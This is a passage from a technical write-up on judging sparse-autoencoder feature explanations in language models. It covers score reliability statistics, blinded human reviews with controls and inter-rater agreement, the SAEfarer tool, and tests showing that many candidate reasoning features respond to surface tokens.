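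where *p* is the uniform probability, *a* is the neuron's activation, and *c* is a guess at whether the image shows the concept. The bars mean that both are measured from their averages, in units of their standard deviations. The guess comes from SigLIP, a model that matches images with words. Each sampled image then gets the weight *p*/*q*, so an image that was 40 times as likely to enter the sample as under uniform sampling counts one fortieth as much. Without this correction, the sample would make the concept look far too common.

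This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy about 13-fold. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. For concepts that it recognised almost perfectly, the average error with 180 images fell from 68% to 9% of the true correlation, but the error stayed at 27% for concepts that it could barely recognise.

The second saving comes from combining the workers' answers with Bayes' rule. Let η be the workers' error rate and β the probability, before anyone looks, that the image shows the concept. If *y* of *m* workers say yes, the probability that the concept is there is

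$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

With an error rate of η = 0.23 and a prior of β = 0.05, two yes answers out of three give a 15% probability that the concept is present. A majority vote would count the image as a definite yes, and a plain average would give it 0.67. Even three yes answers give only 66%. SigLIP can also supply a separate prior for each image. If that prior is 50%, two yes answers out of three give 77%. The formula assumes that every worker is equally likely to err on every image, which is clearly false for ambiguous images, but it still worked better than voting or averaging.

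Combining answers this way reduced the number of ratings needed per image about threefold. In a simulation with 23% errors, the two methods together cut the cost of the evaluation about 40-fold compared with uniform sampling and majority voting. The final study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, with 180 images per pair and three workers per image, and cost $2,160. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that it would have cost about $90,000 without the two methods. The best explanation method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. SigLIP, used without any workers, had only 15% more error than the human study.

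At $2.16 per feature, human labels would cost about $35,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features and $432 for a shortlist of 200. Texts take longer to judge than images, so the real figures would be higher. A team with a limited budget should spend it on the texts that matter most for the features near the top of the ranking.

### Repeating the same scores

Even with perfect labels, a score can change when somebody repeats the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much. They computed four explanation scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) for features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. Each experiment aimed for about 250 active features and changed one thing:

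- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs had trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Random draw:** for each feature, the researchers drew 10 texts from the 100 that activated it most, and repeated this five times. The explainer wrote a new explanation each time.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation.
- **Wording:** the scorer tested the original explanation and three paraphrases of it on the same texts.

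Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To measure agreement between repeated scores, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much scores differ between features, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. If the variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, so three quarters of the variation comes from real differences between features. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for different features do.

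In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

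Simulation and detection scores change little when an explanation is reworded, which suggests that the scorer responds to the meaning. Fuzzing scores have poor reliability even under rewording. But no score comes close to a moderate ICC when the random draw changes, and there is no reason to prefer one draw to another.

The small size of each test probably explains much of this. Detection used 10 activating and 10 inactive texts with yes-or-no answers, so a feature's score can usually move only in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation across features within each draw was also about 0.05, so one different answer from the scorer could move a feature past a large share of the other features. Delphi's tests, with 100 texts of each kind, should be much steadier. For simulation, van der Ben and colleagues describe a prediction for every token, but the instructions they print call for one number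 per text, so each correlation may be based on very few numbers.

The near-zero ICCs for simulation and purity may overstate how unstable the rankings are. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. With about 240 features in each draw, chance variation in individual features can't explain swings this large. The simulation averages for Apertus put the draws in the same order, and the order of the purity averages also matches across the two models. Something must have affected all features at once, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts. The ICC counts such a shared shift as disagreement between draws, even though moving all scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. A shared shift can't explain the low ICC for detection on Pythia, where the averages stayed between 0.61 and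 0.63.

### The top of the ranking

A shortlist depends only on which features come out on top, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the top *k* features from different runs. The Jaccard index of two lists *A* and *B* is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J_k = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)}$$

The lift is the index divided by the value expected if both lists were picked at random from *N* features, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as expected by chance. With 240 features and lists of ten, the expected index is 10/470 = 0.021. Two lists that share one feature have an index of 1/19 = 0.053 and a lift of 2.5, while identical lists have a lift of 47.

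Between random draws, the average lifts for the top ten were:

| Score | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Detection | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Fuzzing | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Purity | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Top-ten lists from two different random draws shared less than one feature on average when ranked by simulation or detection score, and two or three when ranked by fuzzing score. A team that reviewed the ten best features by detection score could repeat the procedure with another draw and get an almost entirely different ten. The paper calls detection the most stable score overall and advises against relying on fuzzing alone, but in this test the fuzzing lists overlapped most.

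A shortlist can be unstable even when the ICC is good. When the explainer changed, detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75, yet the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. The ICC covers the whole range of scores, including those of obviously bad features. Near the top, many features have almost the same score, so small differences decide which ones make the list.

Averages hide most of these changes. The average detection score on Pythia varied only between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, so the test would look very dependable to anyone who didn't follow individual features. Comparing the explanations doesn't reveal the problem either. For one Pythia feature, the five draws produced nearly identical explanations, with an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the explanations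 were so similar, the noise probably came from the texts used to test them.

Changes between corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature responds to bacteria and infections in most corpora but to computer viruses in GitHub code, and its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another feature's label changed from "descriptions of products, services, or technical processes" on the Pile to "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections, so specialised features can't easily explain the disagreement.

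The corpus also affected which features got a score, since 258 Pythia features were active in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. Requiring ten activating texts per feature would have removed about half of the Apertus candidates.

The instability also affects comparisons between whole SAEs. The researchers computed the four scores for three types of SAE and estimated how much of the variation came from the SAE type and from each of the four pipeline choices. On Pythia, the SAE type accounted for at most 2%. On Apertus, it accounted for 15% for detection, compared with 46% for the corpus, and at most 3% for the other three scores. These shares are rough because the experiments only partly overlapped. Still, a small difference in scores between two SAEs in different papers could easily come from the texts used.

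### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test that researchers can run before they trust a set of scores:

1. Choose one factor to vary. Random draws are the default, because they are cheap to repeat and often cause the most trouble.
2. Score the same features several times, changing only that factor.
3. Compute the ICC. A value below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable.
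4. Compute the lift for the top *k* features in each pair of runs. A value below 2 means that the selection is close to chance.

They also ask authors to report the corpus, the method for sampling texts, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

The ICC limit is reasonable, and all four scores fail it on random draws in both models. The lift limit is much too lenient for making a shortlist. In the example with 240 features, two top tens pass if they share one feature, and in a dictionary of 16,384, two lists of 200 would pass if they shared five. A review team should instead look at the plain overlap, meaning the share of its shortlist that would stay on it after another draw.

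The study was also limited to one scorer and one layer per model, with between 100 and 267 features in each condition, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other set-ups. It tested only reliability (whether a score repeats), not validity (whether the score measures how understandable a feature is). A score can be perfectly reliable without being valid. For example, the number of letters in an explanation would pass the Stability Check on rewritten test texts with an ICC of 1, but it would be useless for choosing features.

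Association scores need a similar check. A team can split its labelled texts at random into two halves, rank the features on each half and count how many appear on both shortlists. If the halves are small, the overlap will understate how stable a ranking based on all the texts would be.

### Averaging over draws

The obvious remedy for random variation is to score each feature several times and take the average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If a single score has reliability *r*, the average of *m* scores has reliability

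$$R_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Detection scores had an ICC of 0.178 between draws on Pythia. For the average of ten draws, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.78/2.602 = 0.68. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.071, it gives 0.71/1.639 = 0.43.

| Draws averaged | Detection on Pythia | Detection on Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
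| 20 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A team would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, which counts as good. These predictions assume that the draws are independent and equally informative. Draws from the same pool of 100 texts overlap somewhat, so the real gains may be smaller.

Unreliable scores can keep many of the best features off a shortlist. Suppose a feature's true score is its average over endless draws, and both the true scores and the errors follow a bell curve. With one draw and a reliability of 0.178, only about 69% of the features in the true top 1% would land in the top quarter of the ranking. With ten draws, over 99% would. Scoring the whole dictionary once, discarding most of it and repeating the test only on the rest would therefore lose many of the best features in the first pass. A safer first pass uses more texts per feature, or several draws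 of the cheapest score, and keeps a large share of the dictionary.

Averaging doesn't make every score reliable. If the reliability of a single draw is zero, as the estimates for simulation and purity suggest, the formula gives zero for any number of draws. Part of that problem may be the shift that affected all features together, and ranking the features within each draw before averaging would remove it. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that recurs in every draw. If the scorer always misreads a certain kind of explanation, or the labeller always marks the word "amazing", averaging forty draws will make the ranking more repeatable, but it will still be wrong.

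## Designing the human review

Even a ranking that stays consistent when repeated will contain features that don't belong on it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) ranks features by comparing replies that show a personality trait with replies that don't. For a "quantitative" trait, the top of the list included "Citing research studies and statistics to support factual claims", which fits, and "Mixed safety refusals and borderline harmful content responses", which has no obvious link to numbers. A person can tell these two apart in seconds, but most cases are harder. How well reviewers handle them depends on what the dashboard shows and what they know about the feature beforehand.

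### What each panel can reveal

Most dashboards share a few core panels. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* lists statistics, the output tokens a feature promotes or suppresses, its top activations, and a box for testing it on new text. Many dashboards also show an automatic explanation.

The top activating texts are the natural place to start. If they have nothing in common, the feature is probably not worth more time. But Bricken and colleagues warned that these texts often look more consistent than the rest, so a reviewer who reads only them can miss a second meaning.

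**Samples from lower ranges** guard against this. One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script. Where its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but where it is barely active, only 25% are. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper on the SAEfarer tool, gives two more examples. The texts that activate one feature most strongly are about nuclear weapons, while those that activate it more weakly are about troops in Afghanistan and other international conflicts. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to Star Trek fans and the verb "shuttled". A reviewer who saw only the top examples would give both features names that are too narrow.

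It is debatable how much noise among weak activations should count against a feature. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's predictions more. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* adds some harmless causes of this noise, such as a dictionary too small to give every concept its own feature. These are good reasons not to reject a feature for this noise if the aim is to understand the model. They are less convincing for a feature used as an alarm, because weak activations on unrelated texts would set it off.

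The **activation histogram** shows how much of a feature's activity the examples represent. The Arabic feature's weakest activations include non-Arabic tokens, but 81% of all the tokens that activate it are Arabic, although Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the text. The share of activity that the examples cover also depends on how often the feature is active. One feature on Neuronpedia is active on 0.003% of tokens, and its dashboard uses 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each. At that rate, the feature would be active on about 94 tokens, so twenty examples would cover a fifth of its activity. For a feature active on 3% of tokens, twenty examples would cover about one activation in 4,700.

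The **promoted and suppressed tokens** show approximately how the feature affects the output. The same Neuronpedia feature promotes "Dashboard", "dashboards" and "DASH", with weights of up to 2.17. It suppresses tokens including "wine" and "Bitter", with no weight beyond −0.36. The promoted tokens clearly form a pattern, but the suppressed ones are probably noise.

This panel can also show that a feature's output differs from its input. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that activates on cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Input and output differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. A reviewer who looked only at activating texts would miss what such a feature promotes.

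An automatic explanation saves time when it is right, but a wrong one can mislead reviewers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia's explanation linked to third-person singular verbs. The feature actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the explanation did not activate it. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, a reviewer who read the explanation first could easily look at the examples and agree with it.

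None of these panels shows texts on which the feature should be active but isn't. For example, the Arabic feature misses some cases of the prefix "al-", where a different feature activates instead. To find such gaps, reviewers need the **text box**. The attention-layer study used handwritten sentences to test whether a feature responded when "board" was about to repeat an earlier phrase, as it seemed to, or whenever the model predicted "board". The researchers tried a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk", where the model confidently predicted "board". The feature stayed inactive, but it activated when they put "chalk board" earlier in the sentence, which supports the repeated-phrase explanation.

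Stored examples can also miss what activates a feature. Liu and colleagues studied a feature whose 45 examples on Neuronpedia were mostly about the word "the". They ran nearly every token in the model's vocabulary through the model, each as a separate input. Twenty-two tokens activated the feature, including the Italian "nella" and "nei" ("in the"), and none of them appeared in the stored examples.

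### A review procedure

A review that guards against the main sources of bias could go as follows:

1. Write the acceptance criteria before anyone opens a dashboard.
2. Mix the shortlist with control features, in random order and under neutral ID numbers.
3. Hide each feature's score and rank, and the layer and SAE it came from.
4. Have reviewers write their own description before they see the automatic explanation.
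5. Have at least two reviewers judge every feature separately.
6. Allow "unsure" as an answer, and ask for a short reason for each verdict.
7. Reveal the scores only when all the verdicts are in.

Written criteria stop reviewers from applying a looser standard to a feature they want to accept. Bricken and colleagues' rubric gives up to 3 points for the rater's confidence in an interpretation, up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fit it, up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fit it, and up to 3 for how specific it is. They found features that scored above 8 out of 14 "quite interpretable". The median neuron scored 0, and the median sample from a feature's range scored 12.

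A rubric like this measures only whether a feature makes sense. If the search is for flattery, reviewers also need criteria for what counts as flattery and how much unrelated activity is acceptable. It also helps to ask separate questions. Liu and colleagues had people rate the description of a feature's input, the description of its output and the link between them.

Hiding the score matters because reviewers who know that a feature ranked third will probably try harder to find a pattern in it. Removing the number may not be enough, because if the shortlisted features are all rare and the controls are common, reviewers can tell them apart from the histogram. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models as judges, gave the features anonymous IDs, and sampled them so that every group had the same mix of activation frequencies. The same matching would work for human reviewers.

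The review also needs a rule for "unsure" answers. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people began a study that asked them to describe two features of an image model, one for bare tree branches and one for water. The researchers afterwards removed people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very unspecific. This is reasonable if those people weren't paying attention, but a vague description can also be a sign that the feature is vague, so a review should count such answers instead of dropping them.

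Participants in that study spent an average of 25 minutes on two features, although they also had to score patches of ten images for each one. At 12.5 minutes per feature, one person would need about 42 hours to review 200 dashboards, compared with ten hours at the three minutes assumed so far.

### Early blinded reviews

Several studies from 2024 used parts of this procedure. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compared standard SAEs with a variant that computes separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. Five people rated 150 features from one model, and seven rated 192 from another. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE, layer or part of the layer each came from. The blinding failed in one place because a debugging problem caused the raters to see one group of features separately. The raters gave a verdict on each feature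 and wrote an explanation if they could find one.

The analysis compared ratings by the same person for the same model and the same part of the same layer, so a strict rater was equally strict with both types of feature. Counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new type scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded only that the new features were at least comparable to the other type. Even 342 careful ratings were too few to establish whether a difference this small was real. Only one person rated each feature, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would disagree.

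The raters concentrated on the strongest activations. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a similar study of three SAE types, five raters saw examples from the whole range of activations. Each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs, in random order. They found the three types about equally interpretable.

The attention-layer study used a stricter standard. Its two raters, both co-authors, looked for a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the samples from lower ranges. They accepted 80% of the features from GPT-2 on average, and between 60% and 97% in individual layers. With only 30 features per SAE, the 95% interval for the 60% layer runs from 41% to 77%. That interval reflects only chance in which features were sampled, not mistakes in judging them. The raters inspected the features together. This probably prevented some careless errors, but it hid any disagreement between them.

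All three studies used random samples to estimate how interpretable a dictionary is. A review of a shortlist also has to show whether choosing features by score yields better ones than choosing at random.

### Why controls matter

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, provide a good example. They ranked features by their estimated effect on a task and took the top 30 for each of two tasks. One task was choosing a singular or plural verb, and the other was guessing people's professions from their biographies. Raters scored these two sets of features, a set of random features and three matching sets of neurons from 0 to 100 for interpretability. The averages were:

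| | Random | Top 30, verb task | Top 30, profession task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |

The random group is needed to measure how much the ranking adds. Random features scored 52.8 and top-ranked features 62.3, so the ranking added only 9.5 points, and with 30 features some of that may be chance. For the profession task it added 28.7 points. Ranking neurons, the second control, by effect hardly changed their ratings, so influential units are not automatically easier to understand. Part of the gain for professions may come from the task itself, since many of its features detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to recognise.

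Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers, but they recruited machine learning researchers through a Slack channel. Even these researchers often named a feature after its subject matter, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the ratings for the verb task, which depends on grammar. Rating criteria that explicitly include grammar would help.

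The attention-layer study found an even clearer difference, although it used an automatic test instead of reviewers. The researchers were looking for features that help a model repeat a phrase from earlier in the text, so they scored each feature by how much of it came from a part of the model known to do this. Of the 586 features with high scores, 450 (77%) behaved as expected, compared with 3 of 500 control features (0.6%). The difference is this large partly because the controls all had very low scores. Controls drawn at random from the dictionary would give a fairer estimate of what the score adds.

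### One review with numbers

Suppose a team has 100 shortlisted features and draws 100 controls at random, matched for how often they are active. Two reviewers independently judge all 200, which takes each ten hours at three minutes per dashboard. The team accepts a feature only if both reviewers do, and counts "unsure" as a no. It accepts 30 of the shortlisted features and 8 of the controls.

The difference is 22 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is approximately

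$$(p_S - p_C) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{n_S}+\frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n_C}}$$

where *p* is the share accepted, *n* is the number reviewed, and *S* and *C* stand for the shortlist and the controls. This gives 0.22 ± 0.10, or between 12 and 32 points. The score clearly helped. If the reviewers had accepted 25 controls instead of 8, the interval would run from −7 to 17 points, and the same 30 accepted features would be no evidence that the score was useful. This is why it is hard to judge the 46 of 200 features that passed in the ReasonScore review, which had no controls.

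Reviewing controls takes time, so a team might want fewer. With 25 controls, 2 of them accepted, the interval would run from about 8 to 36 points. This would still show that the score helps, but it would leave a lot of doubt about how much.

The controls also show how often reviewers make mistakes. If only one feature in a thousand is right, nearly all of the 8 accepted controls must be errors, so the reviewers wrongly accept about 8% of what they see. Suppose they do the same on the shortlist and accept every right feature. If *r* is the number of right features there, then

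$$r + 0.08\,(100 - r) = 30$$

so *r* is about 24, and about 6 of the 30 accepted features are wrong. The true number is probably higher, because wrong features on a shortlist look more like right ones than random features do. This calculation makes sense only when right features are rare. If reviewers are judging whether features are understandable at all, many of the accepted controls will deserve it.

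### Measuring agreement

The two reviewers' verdicts on the 100 shortlisted features were:

| | Second reviewer: yes | Second reviewer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: yes** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **First reviewer: no** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 features, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each reviewer says yes 40% of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of features and no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

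$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.58$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. With 100 features, the 95% interval is roughly 0.42 to 0.75, so the second decimal place isn't very informative.

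Kappa is most useful when reviewers reject almost everything. Suppose both reviewers accept 8 of the controls, both reject 84, and they disagree on the other 8, with each accepting 4 that the other rejects. They agree on 92% of the controls, compared with 80% of the shortlist. But two people who each reject 88% of features at random would agree on 79%, so kappa is only 0.62, about the same as for the shortlist.

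Liu and colleagues' 2026 review shows how much experienced reviewers can agree. Two interpretability researchers judged 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. The sample included features with low, middle and high scores, so the reviewers couldn't assume that every feature was good. For 37 of the 40, they agreed on whether a description of the link between the feature's input and output was plausible, giving a kappa of 0.83. Because the sample was small, the interval around kappa is wide, from roughly 0.64 to 1.

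The reviewers agreed less when they had to classify the link. They chose whether its two ends had the same meaning, different but connected meanings, or no coherent connection. Agreement was 70% and kappa was 0.58, which Liu and colleagues call substantial, though that is slightly generous by the usual convention. Reviewers seem able to agree that a description is good while disagreeing about what it implies, so a team should measure agreement on the claim it plans to make.

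A low kappa usually means that the criteria are unclear, and the reviewers' written reasons can help show where. If most of the disagreements come from features that are clean at the top and messy lower down, the team can add a rule for that case and try it on new features. The team should report the agreement from before any discussion, because reviewers who have talked a case over are no longer independent. A high kappa doesn't mean that the verdicts are correct, since Marks and colleagues' raters could have agreed perfectly and still missed the grammar.

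### SAEfarer and its five testers

SAEfarer is a recent attempt to combine the ranking and the dashboards in one program. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* demonstrates it on a model that sorts news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

Users choose a predicted topic and a true topic, and the program ranks features by the share of their activating articles with that combination. Someone who wants to know why the model mistakes technology stories for business news can start with the features most closely tied to that mistake. A button in each row opens the feature's detail page, which has example texts, a text box, a table of the model's right and wrong answers, and a plot of how the model's predictions change with the feature's activation.

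The ranking's simplicity has some drawbacks. A feature active on only two articles, both misclassified, would get a perfect score for errors, so users need to check the column showing how often each feature is active. The score also counts weak and strong activations equally and, as stated in the paper, shows only a correlation with the model's errors.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability tested the program in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and practice questions, they had up to 30 minutes to explore the news model, then completed a questionnaire and an interview. They found the rankings helpful and mostly clear, though it wasn't obvious how to sort by error rate. They scored the program between 70 and 90 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and the average of 79 counts as "good".

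Testers often asked to see whole articles, because the examples show only a few words around the most active token. Some found features with high error rates where the model's errors seemed reasonable, but without the full article they couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong. Short extracts also made features harder to test. If a user pastes one into the text box, the activations may not match the original because the surrounding words are missing. Most testers wanted to see all the features active on one text, and three wanted to search for features by token. One tester called it "a nice tool, for sure" but thought the quality of the SAEs would limit it.

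The pilot tested whether people could use the program, not whether they reached correct conclusions about features. Five students and half an hour would have been too little to test that. SAEfarer displays the error rate beside each feature, which is useful for exploring but unsuitable for a blinded review. A team could use the same program for both by hiding the error-rate columns, along with the table and plot on the detail page, until the reviewers have recorded their verdicts.

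### Who has the last word

In this procedure, the team uses the score to choose which features people review, but bases its claims on the reviewers' verdicts. It should not overturn a rejection because the feature scored high, or average the score into the verdict. When the scores are revealed at the end, a surprising one may be a good reason to review a feature again, but the team should then report both the original and revised verdicts.

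One reason to let people make the final decision is that automated scores can rank the wrong features higher. Bricken and colleagues found that the median explanation score was higher for features from a copy of their model with shuffled weights than for features from the trained model. Many of the shuffled model's features respond to a single token. People rated the trained model's features higher.

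The other reason is that some decisions depend on what a person wants from the model. Marks and colleagues trained their profession classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender always matched profession. One feature with a large effect responds to nursing words, and another responds to female-related words in women's biographies. The ranking doesn't show which of these is a legitimate clue. A person read the evidence, kept the nursing feature, and removed the gender feature along with others unrelated to the job. On test data where gender no longer matched profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

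## Testing the features that reviewers accept

Even a blinded review with controls can accept the wrong feature, because the texts on a dashboard usually come from the same collection used to compute the score. If a model writes "wait" whenever it goes back to check a step, a feature for checking and a feature for the word "wait" would activate on the same passages, and their dashboards would look almost identical. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs texts where the model checks a step without writing "wait", or writes "wait" for some other reason, and the collection may contain neither. Galichin and colleagues ran this risk in the ReasonScore review, because they took both the scores and the dashboard examples from one collection of worked solutions.

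Ma and colleagues designed tests for this problem and applied them to features that an association score had linked to reasoning. None of the features they put through the full set of tests passed.

### Three criteria and a theorem

In their definition, a genuine reasoning feature meets three criteria:

1. **Reasoning specificity:** it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
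2. **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. **Semantic invariance:** its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

An association score tests only for specificity. Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features with high scores to fail the other two criteria. They treat the model's activity during reasoning as the sum of two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other is everything else about the reasoning, which changes with the phrasing and the steps and spreads evenly over many directions. According to their theorem, a sparse code loses almost all of this second part when the number of directions is large, but easily keeps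 the cue. This is because the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every activation, which removes many small activations but not a single large one.

For example, suppose the cue and the rest of the reasoning each have a strength of 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each activation. The cue's activation falls to 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning is spread over four directions, each typically has a strength of 0.5, and the code keeps about half of the total squared activation. If it is spread over 100 directions, each has a strength of about 0.1, and the code keeps only about 1%.

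The theorem assumes that the cue has a direction of its own and that reasoning has none, which is much of what is in dispute. If a model had one stable direction for checking an earlier step, the same argument would imply that an SAE keeps it. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation, so their conclusion depends on the experiments.

### Inserting a few tokens

The researchers compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 texts from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens, and took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*. The reasoning texts came from one of two collections, either solutions to hard mathematics problems or worked-out answers to general questions. There were 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combined each collection with each of seven layers, six from two Gemma 3 models and one from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. Six more covered other models, and two used other ranking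 measures. For the same Gemma layer, the two collections produced shortlists that shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features.

The first test, token injection, checks whether a few words are enough to activate a feature. The program finds the tokens on which the feature is most active in the reasoning texts, then inserts some of them into ordinary text. It tries eight methods, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing other words with them, and inserting short sequences of two or three. For each method, it computes Cohen's *d* between 500 altered texts and 500 unaltered ones. The largest of the eight values determines the feature's class:

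| Class | Effect of inserting tokens |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of at least 0.8, with *p* < 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8, with *p* < 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5, with *p* < 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or no significant effect |

The results varied widely. These are the percentages for six of the configurations:

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
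|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Inserting a few tokens raised activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations for 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main configurations, and for 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations. The results seem reproducible. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reran the whole procedure and got class sizes of 46, 12, 21 and 21, compared with Ma and colleagues' 46, 12, 19 and 23.

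Choosing the best of eight methods probably inflated the numbers only slightly. With 500 texts per group, a *d* of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so few unaffected features would reach it by chance.

A more serious problem is that the headline range includes many weak effects. Only 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations were fully token-driven, and in the two Gemma 2 models at most 8% were. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the mean of 558 on reasoning text. But it raised the median only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the reasoning-text median of 144.

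The paper also reports no results for random features. Most features, whatever they represent, would presumably respond to the tokens that activate them most, so comparing reasoning candidates with random features would show whether the candidates are unusual in this respect.

### Counterexamples from a language model

For the second test, the researchers took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, search for counterexamples:

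1. Gemini reads the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activate it strongly, then proposes a pattern that the feature may be detecting.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if it activates the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrases reasoning texts that activate the feature strongly, changing the wording but keeping the meaning. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation falls below 5% of that maximum.
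4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, or until it has three false positives and three false negatives.
5. It then judges whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature and states its confidence.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. Six of the other 12 came from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the only one of these models trained specifically to reason at length, on mathematics. Gemini also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight configurations as genuine. Counterexamples were usually easy to find. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and three quarters of these needed at most two.

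### One feature in both tests

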